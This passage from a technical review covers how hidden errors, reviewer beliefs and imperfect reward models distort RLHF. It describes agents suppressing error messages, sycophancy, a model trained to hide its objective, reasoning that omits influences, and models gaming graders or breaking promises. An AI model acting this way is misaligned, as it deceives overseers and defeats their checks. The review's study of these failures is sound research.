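Suppose the reviewer thinks both cases are equally likely, and a working CUDA installation is really worth 10 in each. Values of 110 with suppression and −90 without it also average 10, so they would lead to the same choices. A reward model that learned these values would train the agent to suppress errors every time, and comparing more logs could not reveal the mistake.

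Lang and colleagues give an exact condition for when this can happen. Let $\Gamma$ be the calculation that turns rewards for single states into values for whole runs, and $B$ the calculation that turns those values into the reviewer's estimates. The choices determine the true values, up to a constant, only if

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

Any change to the rewards that alters the value of some runs relative to others must also change at least one of the reviewer's comparisons.

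Some facts hidden from reviewers do no lasting damage. In a second example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log shows nothing when NumPy installs correctly, so the reviewer can't tell a successful installation from a skipped one. But rewards add up over the steps of a run, and comparisons between other logs provide enough information to work out both values.

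The researchers tested the correction with a simulated reviewer whose beliefs they had chosen. Ordinary training failed in all four settings, while training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the labels had not ruled out a harmful reward. In the fourth setting, the agent kept hiding errors even when training took the beliefs into account.

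They also mention a simpler remedy, combining many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. Sparse audits could supply the expensive judgements if the auditor sees more than the original reviewer did.

### Interpreting labels through the reviewer's beliefs

Nobody can write down a reviewer's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system, so Lang and Forré propose a coarser description based on features, such as "the code is valid" or "the code has a security hole". They attach the reviewer's judgement to the features the reviewer believed were present, rather than to what actually happened. When someone rewards the robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, the system should learn that holding the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is.

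In the simplest version, the developer needs to know three things before the labels become useful:

- which features the reviewer cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in each full run
- how strongly the reviewer believes each feature is present after seeing what they see

The developer can then calculate how much the reviewer values each feature and apply those values to the true features of every run.

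In one of their examples, a reviewer misses a security hole in a block of code. If the reviewer never believes any of the code has a hole, the labels carry no information about how bad holes are, and a learned reward could even favour them. Adding one block in which the reviewer notices a hole solves the problem. With invented scores, if valid code earns 5 and the same code with an obvious hole earns −15, a hole is worth −20. The system can then lower the score of the block with the missed hole, even though the reviewer approved it.

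The security hole was on the screen, so missing it was a failure of sensitivity. It is treated mathematically like a hidden error message because in both cases the label depends on what the reviewer believes. Either way, the remedy works only if each kind of fault is visible and recognisable to the reviewer at least some of the time.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet, because a developer who could already tell which runs contain security holes would have much less need for the reviewer. Lang and Forré suggest taking the true features from the internal activity of a highly capable AI model. For the reviewer's beliefs, they suggest showing the same model only what the reviewer saw, asking it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe these ideas as preliminary and report no experiments with them. If the capable model also fails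 to represent a fault, the correction doesn't work.

### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Reviewers can also reveal hidden errors by judging the steps that led to a result (process feedback) as well as the result itself (outcome feedback). If the agent's commands count as steps, a reviewer giving process feedback can object to a command that suppresses error messages even when CUDA installs correctly.

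Outcome feedback rewards a right answer even if the steps are wrong. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a medical calculation. The flawed solution uses the wrong patient measurement for one rule, skips a second rule and doesn't check the units for a third. None of these mistakes changes the final answer, so training on outcomes makes such mistakes more likely, even though skipping the second rule could give a wrong answer for another patient.

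To make such faults easier to find, they trained a small language model to write its reasoning in a fixed format that names each step and lists its inputs and outputs. A program could then check, for instance, whether the model had evaluated every rule it had listed. On tasks that required applying a set of medical rules, 14% of the solutions failed this check. Only 21% of those solutions were right, compared with 47% of the solutions that passed.

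For medical formulas, by contrast, 49% of the solutions failed an automatic check of their arithmetic, yet the final answers in those solutions were right 84% of the time, about as often as in the rest. Roughly 41% of the checked solutions therefore had a right answer despite failing the check, and outcome feedback would have rewarded all of them. Some of these faults may be trivial, but a reviewer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether they are.

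People have labelled reasoning steps at scale before. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback on school mathematics problems, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues released about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in mathematical solutions. Lightman's team found that training a checker on steps worked better than training it on outcomes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites this result as a reason to care about the honesty of each step.

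The cost of such labels grows with the length of the solutions. If each of the 800,000 labels took one minute, labelling would take about 13,000 hours. At the 80 cents per usable label calculated earlier for a generalist, it would cost $640,000. With experts at $120 an hour, and the same vendor's share and discard rate, it would cost $3.2 million. These are illustrative figures, not the project's actual costs, but they help explain why later researchers looked for substitutes.

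One substitute is a model that scores reasoning steps. According to Leng and colleagues, developers often build these models for a single field, such as mathematics, and typically rely on a computationally intensive automatic search through many possible continuations. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes another substitute, an AI auditor that doesn't know the right answer and checks only whether the steps support the conclusion.

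In one of their tests, a confident but wrong hint from the user lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on school mathematics from 96.2% to 90.2%. After the auditor's criticism, accuracy recovered to 96.6%. The method works when the model writes good reasoning but gives an answer that contradicts it. It can't catch a conclusion that follows correctly from a false statement. If the agent's account of the installation never mentions CUDA, every step in it may be consistent with the silent log.

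### Whether written reasoning closes the gap

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an agent writes that it will suppress errors to keep the log clean, a reviewer who reads this can see the problem. How useful the reasoning is for an audit depends on how often it includes what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually measure this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports that a 2025 study of this kind found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

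Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written hint led the model to change its answer to the one suggested. The hint was acknowledged in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Changed answers | Share acknowledged |
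|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A hidden data tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same reasoning with keyword rules backed by three other AI judges, instead of with a single AI judge, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It also moved the hint with the professor's opinion from the second-lowest rate to the highest, 97.3%.

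Which text a reviewer reads matters even more. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. Of 10,506 cases, 32.4% contained such words in both places, 55.4% only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither. By this measure, a reviewer who read only the answers would see a sign of the hint in about 33% of cases, and one who also read the reasoning would see one in about 88%.

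The gap was especially large for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its answers. The model wasn't necessarily concealing the hint, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for explanation. The word search is crude. For one kind of hint, it counts "evaluation" as a mention, but a model can use that word without referring to the hint, so the true observability with access to the reasoning may be lower than 88%.

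*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it never names the hint, and that searching for particular words can be misleading. This objection concerns whether the reasoning describes the model's real process. A reviewer needs only a recognisable sign of the influence, and reasoning that omits the professor's opinion doesn't provide one.

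Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They used an AI model to score whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the final output. Leading models scored highly on hard problems. But reasoning can be sufficient to reach an answer without having produced it, and the researchers say their method doesn't replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

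Written reasoning can also contain faults that the model doesn't point out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which people had confirmed a blatantly illogical step. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged all 13 with a confirmed error, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so it would have been a poor filter on its own.

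Training may make a model's reasoning less useful as evidence. According to Young, the 2025 study found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Penalising reasoning that looks suspicious also risks teaching a model to leave out the warning signs without changing its behaviour.

Reviewers who read the reasoning can therefore see many more errors, but an explanation that shows no errors is weak evidence that there were none. In the installation example, reinforcement could lead the agent to suppress errors out of habit, even if the agent never wrote down a reason.

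### Examining the model and its training data

An auditor can use more than what a model writes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested a broader kind of audit by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking teams to find it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors.

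The model also began exploiting the other five, and new ones described to it during a conversation. It had learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would favour, even where users wouldn't want it. The researchers trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The table shows how long they took to discover that it had knowledge of the invented errors.

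| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher hours | Found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without one method for reading the internals | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

The fourth team had neither the training data nor the model's weights. It noticed odd behaviour, and the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours. Without the data, the team couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to show each oddity separately.

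The other teams succeeded by finding the invented documents. These made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million text samples from the model's early training, or about 450 samples. Someone reading 3,000 samples at random would have had a 26% chance of finding at least one. The first two teams searched with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Team 3 wasn't allowed to use these and in practice never looked inside the model. It prompted the model to continue a supposed private note about what not to mention, then used the replies to choose words to search for in the data.

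Team 3's success suggests that access to the data mattered more than access to the model's internals, and Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls access to the data crucial. But the comparison is only suggestive, because there were just four teams and they differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible without the data, since the model would describe the invented study in detail to anyone who knew to ask.

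The search was also unrealistically easy in one respect, because the data contained a written explanation of the model's behaviour, which training rarely leaves behind. Anthropic's researchers found that a text search starting from an odd recipe with chocolate would turn up more recipes, but the model's internal features active during that recipe included some related to reward model errors. Looking inside the model may therefore help when auditors don't know what to search for, though it worked here on a model whose flaw the researchers already knew.

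The full list of the installation agent's commands would be the most useful evidence. If the developer had kept it, a simple search could find every run with suppressed error messages, including the successful ones, and people could check whether CUDA worked in a sample of them. With only the logs and scores, reviewers could not tell the hidden failures from runs in which the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

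## How reward models carry labelling errors into training

If a labeller approves a log with a hidden failure and a reward model learns from that label, that one mistake can affect the scores of thousands of rollouts that nobody reads. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments used about 33 training episodes for every human comparison.

A reward model can score many outputs that nobody has labelled because it extrapolates from the ones people have. Training fits it to patterns that separate preferred outputs from rejected ones, and it applies these patterns to new text. If people usually preferred summaries that mention the writer's main question, new summaries that mention it get higher scores. Summaries that sound certain also get higher scores if people usually preferred those, even when the summaries are wrong.

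### Why more labels cure only some mistakes

Suppose labellers compare a correct but cautious answer with a confident wrong one. Careless labellers make many random mistakes but still pick the correct answer 60% of the time. Labellers who mistake confidence for knowledge make a systematic error and pick the wrong answer 60% of the time. The table shows the probability that most labels favour the correct answer.

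| Number of labels | Careless labellers | Misled labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

More labels make the careless group's verdict more reliable, but they also make the misled group's wrong verdict more certain.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these choices into scores. With many labels from the careless group, the correct answer scores 0.41 higher than the wrong one. The difference would be 2.94 if labellers chose correctly 95% of the time, so random errors shrink it but leave the correct answer ahead. With labels from the misled group, the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher. Training pushes the reward model towards this mistake because putting the wrong answer ahead by 0.41 gives an average loss of 0.67 on these labels, compared with 0.75 for putting the correct answer ahead by the same amount.

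Training the policy then amplifies the mistake. With the drift penalty included, the policy that best satisfies the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 58. The trained policy then gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, although only 60% of the labels favoured it. With $\beta$ at 1, it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time.

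Random errors can also do harm. A reward model may have only a few labels for a rare kind of output, and even 11 labels from careless people leave a one in four chance that the majority is wrong. Training also favours outputs whose scores happen to be too high. If 100 outputs are equally good and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 2.5 on average.

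Real reward models show both effects. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model that had been trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons, among other data. In 26% of those comparisons, the model gave the higher score to the output that people had rejected. It was probably correcting a bad label in some of these cases. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs separately. It agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

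But the two models could also share a bias. Before this training, the reward model scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than otherwise similar text. Afterwards, the gap was 0.81 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula turns an even choice into a 69% preference for the eloquent text. Rewriting text in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to contradict the human label.

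### Over-optimisation

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real performance falls. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against imperfect copies of it. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the gold reward followed the curve

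$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on things such as the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from. The gold reward rises at first, peaks, and then falls. By this formula, it is back at its starting level once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The drift penalty raised the imperfect reward model's score at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones and over-optimised by about as much. The gold reward also came from a model, so the experiments measure the gap between two reward models' scores and leave out human mistakes.

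Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) revisits how far a developer should let the policy move. The reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, so the point at which further training does harm must depend on that number.

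### Why low average error guarantees little

A developer might hope to avoid over-optimisation by making the reward model very accurate. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues examine whether accuracy on the labelled data can guarantee a good policy. They measure the result by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if two conditions together always lead to a regret below a chosen limit $L$:

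- the reward model's average error on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, as a share of the full range of rewards
- the policy is optimal for that reward model

Any distribution that includes every possible output is safe if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the simplest case, with one prompt and a single answer, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{p_{\min}\, L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the share of the labelled data taken up by the rarest output. If that share is one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error has to stay below 0.00000007. Language models can produce so many different outputs that many will be far rarer than this.

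For any fixed $\varepsilon$, a distribution is unsafe if there is a bad policy whose outputs make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the labelled data. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. Its reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but these come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose one in 10,000 labelled outputs is in this style. If the reward model mistakenly gave this style the highest score but scored everything else perfectly, its average error would be only about 0.01% of the reward range. A policy that maximises the score would then give a harmful answer in this style to every harmful request.

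Testing the reward model on more data of the same kind would probably not reveal the fault, because a random sample of 3,000 labelled outputs has only a 26% chance of including any answers in this style. After training, almost any sample of the policy's answers to harmful requests would reveal it.

Choosing the labelled data more cleverly may not help either. If harmful answers come in 100 non-overlapping styles, at least one style must make up 1% or less of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues show that with enough separate ways to fail, every data distribution is unsafe for a given $\varepsilon$.

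These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model meets the conditions, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect real neural networks to do better than the worst case. They leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on average error alone, but it doesn't mean that training will fail.

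### What the drift penalty repairs

The penalty offers some protection. Fluri and colleagues prove that the trained policy will have less regret than the starting model if the labelled data include every possible output, the reward model's error is small enough, and the starting model isn't already the best policy once the penalty is counted. As before, the error may have to be too small to achieve in practice.

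They also prove that training with the penalty remains unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for making a one-in-a-billion answer almost certain is about 2.1 points, so a larger overestimate of that answer's reward outweighs it. For an answer ten times rarer, the penalty is only 0.23 points higher, while the same overestimate adds a tenth as much to the reward model's average error. The penalty therefore grows far too slowly to make up for the lack of labels on rare answers.

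Limiting the range of scores would help. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty can make an answer at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. An answer that started with a one-in-a-billion chance would then stay rarer than one in 45,000.

The penalty does little about systematic errors on common outputs. In the earlier example, the starting model already gave the confident wrong answer half the time. Raising that to 98% incurs a penalty of less than 0.07 points on each wrong answer, much less than the wrong answer's advantage of 0.41.

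### Bounds for a policy that moves away from its labels

A positive result is possible if the policy stays close enough to the labelled data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the reward a policy appears to earn and the reward it really earns. With rewards between 0 and 1, the part of the difference caused by the reward model is at most

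$$C(\pi) \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the labelled data}}$$

The factor $C(\pi)$ measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the labelled ones. It is the root mean square, over the labelled data, of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability in the labelled data. $C(\pi)$ is 1 when the two probabilities are equal for every output.

Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the labelled data is 0.05. If training raises the share of one kind of output from 1% to 2% and keeps the other outputs in the same proportions to each other, $C(\pi)$ is about 1.005 and the bound stays close to 0.05. If training instead raises that share from 0.01% to 20%, $C(\pi)$ is about 20 and the bound is 1, which allows for complete failure because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

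Testing the trained policy on more prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error if the reward model does the scoring. Tang and colleagues' full bound also includes an error from testing on a limited sample. With 10,000 prompts, one output each and typical settings, that error is at most about 0.06 with 95% confidence. A million prompts would lower that limit to 0.006, but the limit on the reward model's error would stay the same. Developers often cap extreme values in the drift penalty to keep training stable, which adds another error that more prompts don't remove.

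The bound supports collecting fresh labels on the current policy's outputs. If an output makes up 20% of both the policy's outputs and the labelled data, it no longer raises $C(\pi)$. But the error in the formula is measured against the true reward, which preference labels usually don't reveal. If the same misled people supply the fresh labels, $C(\pi)$ falls while the error remains. Tang and colleagues don't calculate how many labels a developer would need.

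### How well reward models spot errors

Benchmarks test reward models on outputs whose quality is already known. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in their comparison of models available by mid-2025.

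| Area | What the reward model must prefer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | An answer that stays on topic | 98.4% |
| Safety | The right choice between helping and refusing | 96.7% |
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |

The sixth area, questions with several correct answers, uses a different scoring rule. The model scored 81.2 there, for an overall average of 84.1.

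An accuracy of 84.6% on factual errors means that in 15.4% of cases at least one wrong answer matched or beat the correct one. For an average pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the failure rate is between 5% and 15%, depending on how often several wrong answers did so at once. Real errors may be harder to spot than those in the test, because this part of the test only included answers whose accuracy two language models agreed on. An error that both models missed could count as a correct answer.

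Reward models do much worse when they have to find an error within a chain of reasoning. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, on 3,595 solutions in science and logic. The models had to identify the first wrong step or recognise that there wasn't one. Their score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. Solutions averaged 13.7 steps, so random guessing would score around 7%.

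The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3% on an existing mathematics test but only 37.4% on the new test. Most of the process reward models had been trained only on mathematical solutions, so the drop shows how poorly their scoring can generalise beyond their training data.

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at the four best process reward models. On average, the models missed the first error in 52.7% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 22.7%, so they found the right step in about a quarter. They missed 67.2% of errors that came from false background knowledge and 51.2% of those that contradicted facts stated in the problem. General-purpose language models prompted to do the same job missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

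Three people judged each solution to produce the human reference labels, and the researchers discarded cases where no two judges could agree even after discussion. The hardest errors are therefore probably missing from the test.

An average score can also hide a weakness that training could exploit. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether models prefer correct formal proofs to flawed ones. CompassJudger-14B, a model built to judge other models' outputs, chose correctly in every case where the flaw was inserted Python code, but in 2% of cases where the flawed proof was long and wordy. A policy trained on its judgments could learn to write long, incorrect proofs.

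### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

A reward model with a high benchmark score is useful for choosing among finished answers. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

The scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, because they started from a different model than the policy did or had learned from different kinds of prompts. This is a practical example of the shift that Tang and colleagues describe.

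*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse training results. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The paper concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score.

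Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same policy with each of two reward models that explain their choices in writing, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two models' scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

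Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. One reply is better because it shows sympathy, but a reward model might choose it for its bullet points. A policy trained on that preference can add bullet points without showing sympathy. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

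The exact percentages are less certain, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. It also scored highest of the models tested, which may be partly because it was judging its own answers against its own references. But the difference between the two training runs doesn't depend on those judgements.

Benchmarks also tend to count every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. For example, if a reward model ranks two bad answers in the wrong order but scores a good one far above both, the policy can still learn to give the good one. When the researchers weighted mistakes by their likely harm, accuracy usually predicted training results better, though the link was sometimes still weak.

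### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

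The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.14. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery.

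OpenAI's automatic evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers who spent time talking with the model were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

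The user test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement, as in the example of the misled labellers. There were fewer expert testers, but they judged the model against OpenAI's intended behaviour and not just by whether they liked an answer.

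The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. This is OpenAI's own account and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it doesn't establish that user feedback was the main cause.

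OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far a small preference in a reward can spread. It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT gave higher scores to outputs containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

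The reward applied only to responses with the personality, but the habit also spread to responses without it. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's outputs as examples for further training. OpenAI could trace the habit because "goblin" is easy to search for, but no single word would reveal a preference for confident wrong answers.

### When the policy learns what its grader wants

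A policy might learn particular habits that happen to earn reward, or it might learn more generally to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart, because a policy that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about their grader.

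The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed neither preference would have a gap of zero.

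They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a single reinforcement learning run. Later versions tended to side more with the grader over both users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader's wishes specifically, not to authority in general.

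The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could finish its task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, the average gap on one coding-style test rose from 33 to 86 points. The method also usually identified which authority a model had been trained to please.

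The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. They also come from a single run and from beliefs the researchers had planted. They do support the concern that reinforcement learning can teach a model to optimize for the grader's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

This matters for audits because an auditor is also a grader. If a policy can detect which outputs people will check, it may behave well on those and differently on the rest. A random sample would then give a misleadingly low error rate, even if the auditors recognised every error they saw. Auditors can avoid this by waiting until the policy has produced its outputs before choosing which ones to check, so that nothing in the task reveals the choice.

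## Replacing human labels with AI judges and automatic tests

Developers increasingly use AI models and automatic tests instead of people to grade a policy's outputs during training. These graders can check every rollout rather than a small sample, but this helps only if they can detect the errors. An AI judge is a particularly doubtful choice if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

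### How each substitute produces a reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller. It reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one, following written principles such as a preference for honest answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, uses one fixed set of principles for every task. The AI's choices can train a reward model, as human choices do. Developers can also use an AI judge's verdicts directly as the reward, for example by asking the judge eight times whether an answer is correct and taking the share of "yes" votes.

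Rubric grading splits the judgement into smaller questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. An AI grader decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for a warning about side effects. An answer that leaves out the dose should earn 0.7. If the grader credits the dose anyway, the answer earns 1, as much as a complete one.

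Automatic tests of code or answers need no judge during training, but they work only for tasks where someone can write the check beforehand.

### The case for the substitutes

AI judgements are far cheaper than human ones. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that answering 1,000 logic problems cost $1.26 with GPT-4o-mini and $103 with GPT-5, or about 0.1 to 10 cents per answer. A judgement that involves a similar amount of text should cost about as much. At 10 cents each, judging all 10,240 rollouts of the small training run would cost about $1,000, compared with $205,000 for 10-minute reviews by engineers.

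AI graders also agree with people fairly well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human experts who had graded medical and scientific answers against rubrics. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both wrongly credited and wrongly refused criteria. These scores are within the range of agreement between human graders in earlier studies, although people who agree can share a mistake.

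These advantages have made the substitutes common. Lambert writes that many teams new to the field use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human preference data. He adds that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models. Among models whose training is public, Helff and colleagues list Olmo 3 as trained with both AI judges and automatic tests, and Ministral 3 as trained with AI judges only.

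### Mistakes that judges share with other models

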